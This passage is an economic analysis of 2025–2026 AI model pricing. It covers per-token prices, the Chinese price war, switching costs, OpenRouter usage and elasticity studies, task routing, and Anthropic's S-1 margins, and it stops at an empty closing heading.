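The table shows prices in dollars per million tokens. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's pages, and the GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's price list. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the table uses the OpenAI price that ModelIndex recorded, and for Kimi K3, it uses the launch price that 心怡 reported.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 8.00 | 40.00 | November |
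| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 8.00 | 40.00 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 4.00 | 20.00 | October |
| Kimi K3 | open | 3.00 | 15.00 | July |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | 2.00 | 10.00 | October |
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 2.00 | 10.00 | September |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 0.10 | 0.50 | September |

K3 launched at the same price as Claude Sonnet, as 心怡 points out. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling mid-priced closed models for a third less. Open models are therefore not always cheaper, at least when customers buy them from their developer. But K3 is unusually large, and most open models cost far less. In March 2026, according to Du, Alibaba's Qwen models cost an average of $0.24 per million tokens on OpenRouter and Anthropic's cost more than $3, though those averages don't account for quality.

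### Price per token and price per job

As Thompson pointed out about K3, a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper job. Developers charge separately for new input, reread input and output:

cost of an attempt = new input × input price + reread input × reread price + output × output price

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. These tokens would cost $0.50 at Claude Opus 5.5's prices and $0.375 at K3's launch prices. If K3 needed a third more tokens for the same work, the session would cost the same on both models.

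GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but used about a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so each task cost about the same, according to Artificial Analysis figures that MindStudio reports. Astra also scored a couple of points higher. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

The amount of text in a token also varies between models. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones. For the same English document, a newer Claude model at $4 per million tokens therefore costs about as much as an older one at $5.20.

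Failed attempts also cost money. If a customer can recognise a failure and keeps trying until the model succeeds, the average price of a finished job is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs $0.80 per finished job, while one that costs $0.60 and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $0.67. Forlini (2026) writes in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Opus 5.5 costs more than its closest OpenAI competitor but could be the better deal if it gets things right more often.

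For agents, the price of rereading can matter more than the headline price, because an agent typically sends the model its whole working history at every step. The developer charges less for text that the model has already processed. If an agent takes 100 steps and the model rereads 100,000 tokens each time, it rereads 10 million tokens. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it kept the headline price at $10 and $50 but cut the price of rereading by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The cut, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, would reduce the agent's rereading bill from $10 to $2.50.

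### The Chinese price war

In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10. Within about two weeks ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a price 99.3% below the industry's, Alibaba cut its prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free.

Du tested the whole price series for a change in trend and found the strongest one on 1 May 2024. The result looks statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), but picking the strongest of many dates makes chance patterns look stronger than they are. OpenAI also launched GPT-4o that month at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the data can't show how much of the change was due to China.

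心怡 explains that the large companies could afford the loss from charging nothing because free models brought customers to their cloud businesses, where they could earn the money back. Start-ups had no such business, and their serving costs were higher than the large companies' prices, so they would have lost money on every sale by matching those prices. In January 2025, investor Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI gave up pre-training very large models, and the team working on them joined Alibaba's cloud division.

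Prices then went up again. In August 2025 the technology site Zhidongxi found that over 70% of the 17 Chinese suppliers it looked at were raising prices. DeepSeek, which had started the price war, raised its output price by 50%. In February 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5 and raised its prices by 67% to 100%, the first time a Chinese open model had cost about as much as Claude. Moonshot had once charged 60 yuan per million tokens for its model with the longest memory. It cut this to 10 yuan for input and 30 for output, then launched K3 at $3 for input and $15 for output, or roughly 20 and 100 yuan. In July 2026 DeepSeek doubled the price of its best model at busy times of day, while cutting the price of its cheapest model as far as it could.

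心怡 sees this as the normal outcome in a commodity market, where companies with high costs leave and the survivors raise prices enough to earn a thin profit. That explanation fits the end of free models well, but it is less convincing for GLM-5 and K3. Both were much better than the models they replaced, so their developers may have been charging for quality. DeepSeek's peak prices suggest a third explanation, a shortage of chips. A shortage can raise the price of a commodity too, as with electricity, which often costs more when demand is high.

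The price increases are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the argument, because GLM-5 and K3 have open weights and this was not enough to keep their prices low. If other providers could run the models much more cheaply, Zhipu and Moonshot should have struggled to charge so much. Perhaps few providers had the chips, or perhaps customers trusted the developer to run its own model properly.

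### The American cuts of 2026

American prices started to fall in earnest two years after China's. On 15 June 2026 the business site Caixin relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large price cuts (*AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变*, 2026). Companies were complaining about the cost of AI and switching to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. OpenAI also expected Anthropic to cut its prices.

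The largest price cuts were for models below the top of the range. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens in July and $20 by late September, which OpenAI called a promotional price. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a better model, at $10. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI's cheapest new model, GPT-6 Luna, also cost at most half as much as its predecessor. Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5.

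Prices for the top models held until November. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2, also 20% less than its predecessor, and cut the price of rereading from $1.00 to $0.40. Forlini writes that professionals seem quick to switch to a cheaper model that works as well, and cites a report that OpenAI's coding tool had been gaining on Anthropic's because it was cheaper.

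This pattern fits *p* = *c* + *d* fairly well. Prices fell most for everyday work, where open models are good substitutes, and least for the hardest work. Business customers at a San Francisco conference said open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were both helping them control costs, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. But the price cut at the top of the market seems to come from competition between two closed developers, and it would probably have happened even if no open model had come close to matching theirs.

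OpenAI, however, says it cut prices in September because it had learned to run its models more cheaply. If its costs fell by the same percentage as its prices, its serving margin on each sale stayed the same. Published prices don't show whether this happened, but Anthropic's gross margin of at least 65% suggests that American prices were still well above serving cost. American developers can therefore afford low prices for much longer than the Chinese start-ups could in 2024.

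## Whether customers switch to cheaper models

If American prices are still well above serving cost, customers must have some reason to stay. They may be paying for better results, which is the premium *d*, to avoid the trouble of switching, or both. Once open models catch up, better results are no longer a reason to stay, but the trouble of switching can still keep customers from leaving.

### What a change of model involves

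Dubach's two lines of code can send a request to a different model, but they don't ensure equally good work. A company usually has to rewrite its prompts (its written instructions to the model), because they contain fixes for one model's quirks. It also has to repeat its tests, because the new model will fail in different places. Agents take more work, since a model that calls programs in a different order or stops sooner can break a process with dozens of steps. The company also has to move its agents' stored histories and notes, and pay the new supplier full price to process them the first time. In a large company, the security department will ask who can see the data. Lawyers have to agree a new contract, perhaps while the old one still commits the company to a minimum spend.

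Together these make up the switching cost, *S*. Let *N* be the number of jobs the company will do before it would change models again anyway. The most a developer can charge an existing customer is then

*p* = *c* + *d* + *S*/*N*

where *c* is still the open model's price for the job and *d* is what the better quality is worth. Suppose an open model costs $1 per attempt and fixes 90 software faults out of 100, so that *c* and *d* are both $1, as in the earlier example. The table shows what three customers would pay for the closed model.

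| Customer | *S* | *N* | *S*/*N* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20,000 | 10,000 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Medium | $100,000 | 200,000 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Large | $1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | $0.10 | $2.10 |

The large customer would spend 50 times as much on moving as the small one, but it would spread the cost over 1,000 times as many jobs. If the developer charges $2.25, the small customer would save $2,500 by leaving, far less than the $20,000 it would spend on moving. The large one would save $2.5 million, or $1.5 million after the cost of moving. The customers who bring in the most money therefore have the most reason to leave, and developers often have to give them discounts.

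This holds only if the large customer's jobs are alike. A bank with 300 small AI tools has 300 sets of prompts and tests, so for switching models it resembles 300 small customers. A company with the same bill but a single application has only one set.

Switching costs also protect a developer less than the formula suggests. A company building a new application has nothing to rewrite, so *S* doesn't keep it from choosing an open model. Customers who stay with one developer still have to repeat many of their tests whenever it replaces a model, so only the extra work of switching holds them back. A competitor can also pay for the move. Marty Kausas, who runs the customer support company Pylon, said the company had received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one vendor in 2026, and that he saw "zero loyalty" among customers. His account appears in ChinaTechNews's *maxxing puts OpenAI and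 Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), which draws on reports in the Wall Street Journal and Fortune.

### Know-how tied to one model

Even if an open and a closed model were equally good, a company might do better work with the one it already knew. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analysed this situation mathematically, and revised the paper in November 2026. In their model, a company builds an application on one developer's AI model. Later a newcomer offers an equally capable one, and the company decides whether to move. Either way, it has to adapt a model to its product again:

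cost of staying = base cost / (1 + *kα*)

cost of moving = base cost / (1 + *η*)

Here *α* is how much people have used the application so far, and *k* is how much the company learns specifically about that developer's model from each unit of use. *η* is how much material the developer has published, such as tools and configurations, that also helps with a competitor's model. If the two developers charge the same, the company stays with its current developer as long as *kα* is at least as large as *η*.

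In one of the paper's illustrations, *k* is 0.03. If the first developer publishes nothing that helps a competitor, the application gets 8 units of use, so 1 + *kα* is 1.24 and staying costs 19% less than moving. If the developer publishes as much as it can (*η* = 0.55), use rises to 12.4 units because the model is easier to build on. But *kα* is then only 0.37, which is too low to keep the company, so it leaves. A closed developer therefore keeps its customers more easily than an open one.

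A developer may have to cut its price to keep a customer. Developers in the illustration can charge a fee of either 2 or 0.8, and the newcomer always charges 0.8. Xu and colleagues consider only cases where know-how is too weak to stop the company from leaving at the high fee, so the first developer has to match the newcomer. If the first developer could choose any fee, under the same formulas it could charge about 1.74 without losing the customer, which is more than twice the newcomer's price for a model that is no better. The premium can be this large because the company earns 10 per unit from its own users, so the fee is small compared with the revenue at stake.

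The paper doesn't estimate *k* for any real company. It proposes giving teams different amounts of practice with a model and comparing their costs on new tasks. Whether customers switch depends a lot on how well their experience carries over to another model. A company's test cases work with any model, but its knowledge of where Claude tends to go wrong is useful only with Claude. When Xu and colleagues let experience carry over, it became harder for the first developer to keep the customer.

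### Buyers in 2025

The best public data on what buyers do comes from OpenRouter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's prices from July 2023 and its daily usage from January 2025, both up to December 2025, along with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. Among models with equal benchmark scores, open ones cost almost 90% less than closed ones. But open models' share of tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. New use had gone to cheap closed models such as xAI's Grok Code Fast 1.

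Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, similarly found that closed models accounted for an average of 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue in OpenRouter's data. Closed models cost six times as much per token as open models, which the paper also expresses as an 84% discount for open models. These figures are consistent, since 80% of tokens at six times the price would bring in 96% of the revenue.

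Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. If all these customers had switched, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of everything spent there. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled this up using three estimates of the market's total size. The estimated savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion a year, and their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion, about 70% of all spending.

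The $24.8 billion is best read as the combined effect of everything that benchmarks leave out. That includes switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, which Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate. It also includes real differences in quality. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of the open models that scored higher on benchmarks were probably worse at the customer's actual work. Others may have needed more tokens for the same job. Customers would not save the whole sum if they all switched to open models, because closed developers would cut their prices first.

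Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, asked where customers go when a price rises. It covers 53 models over 27 weeks, from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Individual models hardly ever changed price, so Lisk combined them into 20 products, such as all of one developer's flagship models, and estimated

ln(*s*ⱼ) − ln(*s*₀) = *α* ln(*p*ⱼ) + *σ* ln(*s*ⱼ|g) + other factors

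The left side compares product *j*'s share of the market with the share of customers who use none of the 20 products. *p*ⱼ is the product's price (*α* here measures the effect of price, not use), and *s*ⱼ|g is its share of its group, open or closed. *σ* would be 0 if customers ignored the difference between the groups and close to 1 if they almost never switched from one group to the other. Lisk's estimate is 0.78. If one closed product's price rose by 10%, use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3%, and use of an open one by less than 0.1%.

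If that is right, open models put little direct pressure on closed ones, and Anthropic threatens OpenAI much more than Moonshot does. But a weakness of Lisk's method is that the price of a combined product falls whenever customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no seller has changed anything. Lisk corrects for this using the number and quality of competing products. The correction works only if these affect demand solely through prices and shares within a group. Most open models are also cheap, so part of the divide between open and closed models may be a divide between cheap and expensive ones.

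Launches in 2025 fit Lisk's account. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Demirer and colleagues saw use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Customers were replacing one Claude model with another. But this loyalty had limits, since Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year, and none of December's ten most popular models had existed in February.

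### How strongly use responds to price

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of −1, a price cut increases the quantity bought just enough to keep revenue the same. If the quantity increases by less than that, revenue falls.

Demirer and colleagues measured price elasticity among inference providers selling the same open model. Using 32,539 daily observations, they compared providers of one model on the same day, so differences between models couldn't distort the result. The elasticity was −1.11, which means a provider that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. In a perfect commodity market, it would be far larger in magnitude, because nearly every buyer would go to the cheapest provider. So even identical weights didn't trade as a commodity in 2025. Some providers were over five times as fast as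 others, and prices for the same model varied widely. Customers might respond more strongly over months than over days.

Lisk's estimate for the combined products is lower, at −0.78, but becomes −1.10 under a different assumption about total market size. If −0.78 were the full long-run response, OpenAI and Anthropic could have earned more revenue from less usage by raising prices. They cut prices instead, so they presumably expected customers to respond more strongly over time.

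Until the end of 2025, customers spent much of what they saved on better models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a revised version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. According to passages quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* ("LLMs are getting radically cheaper"), companies upgraded as prices fell, which kept the average price of a token fairly stable. The benchmark score of the model producing the typical token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

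Lower prices no longer seem to be increasing the total that customers spend on OpenRouter. Kedrosky (2026) reports in *Chart of the Day* that spending there had levelled off by late November 2026, after token prices fell 13-fold in a year, and that elasticity is approaching zero. Either claim supports this conclusion, but they conflict if they cover the same period. For spending to stay level while prices fell 13-fold, use would have to rise 13-fold, which is an elasticity of −1. With an elasticity of zero, spending would have fallen as much as prices.

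### The GPT-5.6 discount test

In 2026, OpenRouter and OpenAI ran something close to an experiment, described in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Two of OpenAI's new models, Terra and Luna, sold at half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August, while a third, Sol, stayed at full price as a comparison. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, so for the rest of the test, customers paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than at launch.

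The last two columns of the table follow from the other figures, ignoring the first three days, when the discounts were smaller.

| Model | Price, against launch | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | −1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | −1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | none |

Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three-quarters of the gain came from other developers' models and the rest from OpenAI's other models. The elasticities therefore reflect customers switching between models as well as using them for more work, so the market as a whole must have responded less to price.

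OpenRouter reports that about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the test were still using them afterwards, and that 18% used them at least as much as before. The follow-up lasted only six days, so customers who use a model once a fortnight count as lost. Both prices doubled overnight when the test ended, although OpenAI's own cuts remained and Luna still cost 80% less than at launch. Daily tokens were nevertheless 38% higher than during the test, so the customers who stayed must have been much larger than the average participant. The discount helped offset the expense and effort of their switch to OpenAI's models.

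OpenRouter grouped all the other developers together when it calculated where the gain came from, so the test doesn't show how much open models lost. Most large developers' volumes rose during the period, but Anthropic's fell. This fits Lisk's estimates, which would predict that customers move from one closed developer to another.

Open models may still have affected the price. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that without the 80% cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from Chinese open models, although OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient systems. If the pressure mattered, open models lowered a closed developer's prices even though many of its customers did not switch, and usage figures alone would not show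 this effect.

### Chinese models take the lead in tokens

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers over 100 trillion tokens of use up to November 2025. The researchers could see each request's model, time and length but not its text. They found that open models had reached about a third of tokens, and wrote that the market had settled at roughly 30%. The share of Chinese open models had grown from 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

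The 30% level didn't last. From the beginning of May 2026, Chinese models led American ones every week, and in July five Chinese open-weight models took the top five places, according to Axios. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, 111 trillion of them through the six Chinese models in the top nine. The weekly comparison covers only the most popular models, but even if all the other tokens had gone to American models, the Chinese share that week would have been 53%.

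Much of this comes from a single small model. In early December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, more than the rest of the top ten combined, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Its volume was down 28% from the week before, and that of Tencent's Hy4 flash, in fifth place, was down 65%. Customers who needed a security review and a new contract to switch models couldn't have moved that fast.

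The a16z study contains evidence of both switching and loyalty. New open models often won large shares within weeks, which Aubakirova and colleagues took as a sign of low switching costs. Yet some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than people who came later. In *State of AI*, a summary of the findings, a16z wrote that users switch when a new ability changes what they can do, and then don't switch back. Being first to make a task possible may therefore be worth more than being slightly better at it. That would favour the closed developers, as long as they keep being first.

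### Tokens and revenue

A model's share of tokens is a poor guide to its share of revenue. In the same early December week, Claude Opus 5.5 handled 9.8 trillion tokens and GPT-6 Luna handled 7.4 trillion. At their list prices for new input, $4 and $0.10 per million tokens, Opus would have brought in $39 million and Luna $0.7 million. DeepSeek's 77.8 trillion tokens would have brought in $7.8 million at Luna's price. Real bills differ because output costs more and reread text costs less, but these differences are unlikely to change the revenue ranking.

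Spending on OpenRouter follows the same pattern. Writing and changing software accounts for 16.2% of it, the largest share of any task. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that software spending in November and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, a German-language article on a Chinese state news site.

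Closed models have still lost market share. Suppose open models now process 60% of tokens, and a token from a closed model costs 6.2 times as much, the ratio Nicolas found for October. Closed models would then receive about 80% of the money, compared with over 95% in Nagle and Yue's data. That would be a serious loss within a year, though far smaller than their loss in share of tokens. OpenRouter earned about 60% less per token as developers moved easier work to cheap open models, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics*.

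### Large companies

OpenRouter makes switching look easier than it is for most companies. Its customers are mainly developers and start-ups who chose the service because it lets them change models. They have one contract, one bill and one way of sending requests for every model, so for them *S* is close to zero. Many large companies instead buy from a cloud provider that has already passed their security review. According to ChinaTechNews, the main AI services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google still didn't offer the latest Chinese open models in July 2026, so their customers would have had to take on a new supplier to get them.

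The Azure records give some idea of how established companies behave. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. But most of these companies still used a single model for over 90% of their work, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Azure sold few closed models other than OpenAI's in that period, so the records can't show how many companies left OpenAI for Anthropic or used both.

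Large companies had become more willing to try Chinese models by 2026. The research firm IDC surveyed 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose. One in five reported extensive use, which is the more informative figure because a single small experiment would count towards the 47%. Using these models also carries political risk. Congress was investigating Airbnb and Cursor over their use of Chinese models, and an analyst at Gartner warned companies that publicly naming such a model could damage their reputation.

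OpenRouter's data also misses companies that run open models on their own chips or buy access to them directly from an inference provider. These companies often have the most work to move to cheaper models. The share of open models among large companies could therefore be higher or lower than OpenRouter's figure, and no public study shows which.

### Splitting work between models

A company can move only part of its work to cheaper models by sending each task to the cheapest one that is good enough, a practice known as routing. OpenRouter's users as a group were already doing something similar in late 2025, when they paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine marketing and $0.17 for translation.

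Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, estimated the cost of building a web browser from scratch at just over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, according to ChinaTechNews. The cost fell to $1,339 when Cursor's own model, Composer, shared the work with Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic had received the full $1,339, closed developers' income from the job would have fallen by 87%. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open Kimi model. It has an interest in the result because it sells Composer, and some of the saving may come from replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus.

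Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, trained the open model GLM-5.2 further and gave it a way to call Claude Fable 5 when a task looked hard. Harvey therefore runs most tasks on weights it controls and pays Anthropic only for the rest. DoorDash sends what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi. Coinbase's chief executive said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM.

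A sharp price rise can make a customer pay *S*, as happened at the telecoms company Telnyx. It ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model through a subscription costing $200 per employee, until Anthropic stopped allowing that kind of use. Its chief executive said paying by the token would have cost "like 100 grand per day". At that price, a $1 million rebuild that cut the bill by three-quarters would pay for itself in two weeks. Telnyx now runs 1,400 agents on Z.ai's models. Fable plans the work, open models carry it out, and OpenAI's Sol reviews the results.

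Harvey and Telnyx kept using closed models for the hardest and most valuable parts of the work. Whether the models' developers lose money by keeping only those parts depends on what they can charge for them. The company in the earlier example would pay $1 per attempt for an open model that fixes 80 faults out of 100, or up to $4 for a closed one that fixes 95. Suppose it now tries the open model first and sends only the 20 failures to the closed model, which fixes 15 of them. Engineers charge $20 per fault, so each attempt by the closed model saves the company an average of $15, which is the most it would pay. Each attempt costs the developer $1.50 to run.

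| How the company uses the closed model | Attempts | Price | Revenue | Left after serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For everything | 100 | $4 | $400 | $250 |
| For failures only, at the old price | 20 | $4 | $80 | $50 |
| For failures only, at the highest price | 20 | $15 | $300 | $270 |

If the developer keeps its old price, it loses four-fifths of its revenue and margin, but at the highest price it earns slightly more than before from a fifth of the work. So routing doesn't necessarily hurt a developer if only its model can do the hard tasks. But if another closed model can fix the same 15 faults, competition will keep the price far below $15, and the developer will have only a little work at an ordinary price. The example also assumes that the company can recognise a failure at no cost. If it can't, sending everything to the better model may be safer.

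Prices in 2026 fall between these cases. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for Fable as for Opus, so it earns a premium on the hardest work. But November's price cuts for the top models came just as customers were learning to use those models only for such work.

Growth in use could make up for the closed developer's lost revenue. In the example at the old price, the company's bill for models falls from $400 to $180, and the closed developer needs five times as many jobs to recover its revenue. That would take an elasticity of about −2, roughly twice the short-run estimates from OpenRouter. Over longer periods, use has grown much faster than those estimates imply. OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose almost eightfold between March and November 2026, and Anthropic's revenue kept rising while customers such as Coinbase were moving work elsewhere. Much of that growth came from agents doing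 jobs that earlier models couldn't do at any price, so further growth depends on developers continuing to release better models.

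## Whether model developers recover their costs

Closed developers stay ahead by releasing new models, but each model requires heavy spending on researchers, failed experiments and the final training run. The model's revenue, minus the cost of serving it, has to cover that spending, preferably before competitors match the model and its price falls.

### A break-even example

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on a new model, which then brings in $1 billion a month at a serving margin of 60%. That leaves $600 million a month after serving cost, so the developer recovers its outlay in ten months. In general,

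months to break even = *F* / (*m* × *R*)

where *F* is the outlay, *m* is the serving margin and *R* is monthly revenue.

Open models have recently caught up with closed ones in about four months. After four months, this developer has recovered $2.4 billion and still needs $3.6 billion. If competition pushes the price down to serving cost, the developer will never recover the rest. If the price only halves and customers use the model as much as before, revenue falls to $500 million a month while serving still costs $400 million. The serving margin drops from 60% to 20%, and recovering the remaining $3.6 billion takes another three years. The model will be out of date long before then.

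Sales growth can still let the developer recover its costs if it comes early enough. The table shows the first four months at different rates of sales growth. The second row uses Anthropic's growth rate from the third quarter of 2026, and the third row uses its rate from the second quarter, both converted to monthly rates.

| Sales during the four-month lead | Revenue | Left after serving cost | Still to recover |
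|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a month | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $1 billion, growing 14% a month | $4.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $1 billion, growing 35% a month | $6.6 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $2.5 billion a month | $10.0 billion | $6.0 billion | nothing |

Even with growth of 35% a month, a developer recovers only two-thirds of its outlay. It does better if it already has many customers when it launches the model, because training costs the same however many there are. With sales of $2.5 billion a month from the start, a four-month lead is just long enough to recover the outlay. But if the next model costs $15 billion, the developer will need sales of $6.25 billion a month to recover that in four months, so its sales have to grow as fast as its spending on new models.

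Growth in use helps the developer much less after the price has halved. Each job then leaves a sixth of the margin it used to, so customers would have to use the model six times as much to bring the developer back to $600 million a month.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

A company must publish its accounts in a Form S-1 before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, with results up to the end of June. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter. The table uses figures from these filings as reported by Sacra and in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Most of the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

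| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

The computing costs in the table include training and research as well as serving, so revenue per dollar of computing is a poor measure of the serving margin. It does show how quickly the business has improved since early 2025, when Anthropic took in only about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

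Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, and its computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, four-fifths as much. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than the same computing under multi-year contracts. The company also said it had booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme.

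Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term rentals are an ordinary business cost, but they suggest that Anthropic had reserved too few computers, which would be less likely if its customers were leaving.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives employees as pay. This margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Pay in shares came to roughly $1.1 billion in the third quarter. It used no cash, but it is a cost to the other shareholders, who then own a smaller part of the company.

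Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing notes that convert into shares and similar financing, which has little bearing on whether the company recovers its costs. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares it owes the holders of these notes, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. Over the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

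### What the 85% margin measures

The most quoted figure from the filing is the 85% margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from The Information. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion producing the tokens it sold, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That leaves 85% of revenue, so the figure is almost certainly a gross margin, which excludes the cost of training. Dina (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, that an earlier figure of 80% left out training costs.

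Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research. That figure must include other spending, because Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in total over the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

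The same half-year produces very different margins, depending on which costs one subtracts from revenue.

| Costs subtracted, first half of 2026 | Left over | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tokens sold | $13.9 billion | 85% |
| All computing and infrastructure | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| All operating costs | −$0.7 billion | −4% |

Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving its customers, then spent slightly more than that on research, sales and administration. For its gross margin to be 65%, the lowest reading, another $3.3 billion would have to be counted as a cost of serving customers. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That estimate is probably so low because it counts much of the computing for research as a cost of sales.

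A developer with a high serving margin may still be unable to afford a price war, because a price cut reduces its operating margin much more than its serving margin. For every $100 of revenue in the first half, Anthropic spent $15 on serving customers and about $89 on everything else. If it had cut all its prices by 20% and sold the same number of tokens, revenue would have been $80. The serving margin would have fallen from 85% to 81%, and the operating margin from −4% to −30%. To make up for the cut, Anthropic would have had to sell about 31% more tokens.

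The margin is also very new. By Kahn's figures, serving costs rose 135% in a year while revenue rose 14-fold, which implies a gross margin of about 12% in the first half of 2025. Token prices did not rise over that year, so most of the improvement must have come from cheaper serving or from customers choosing more profitable models. Lower serving costs protect Anthropic's margin only as long as competitors can't match them.

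### Whether a generation pays for itself

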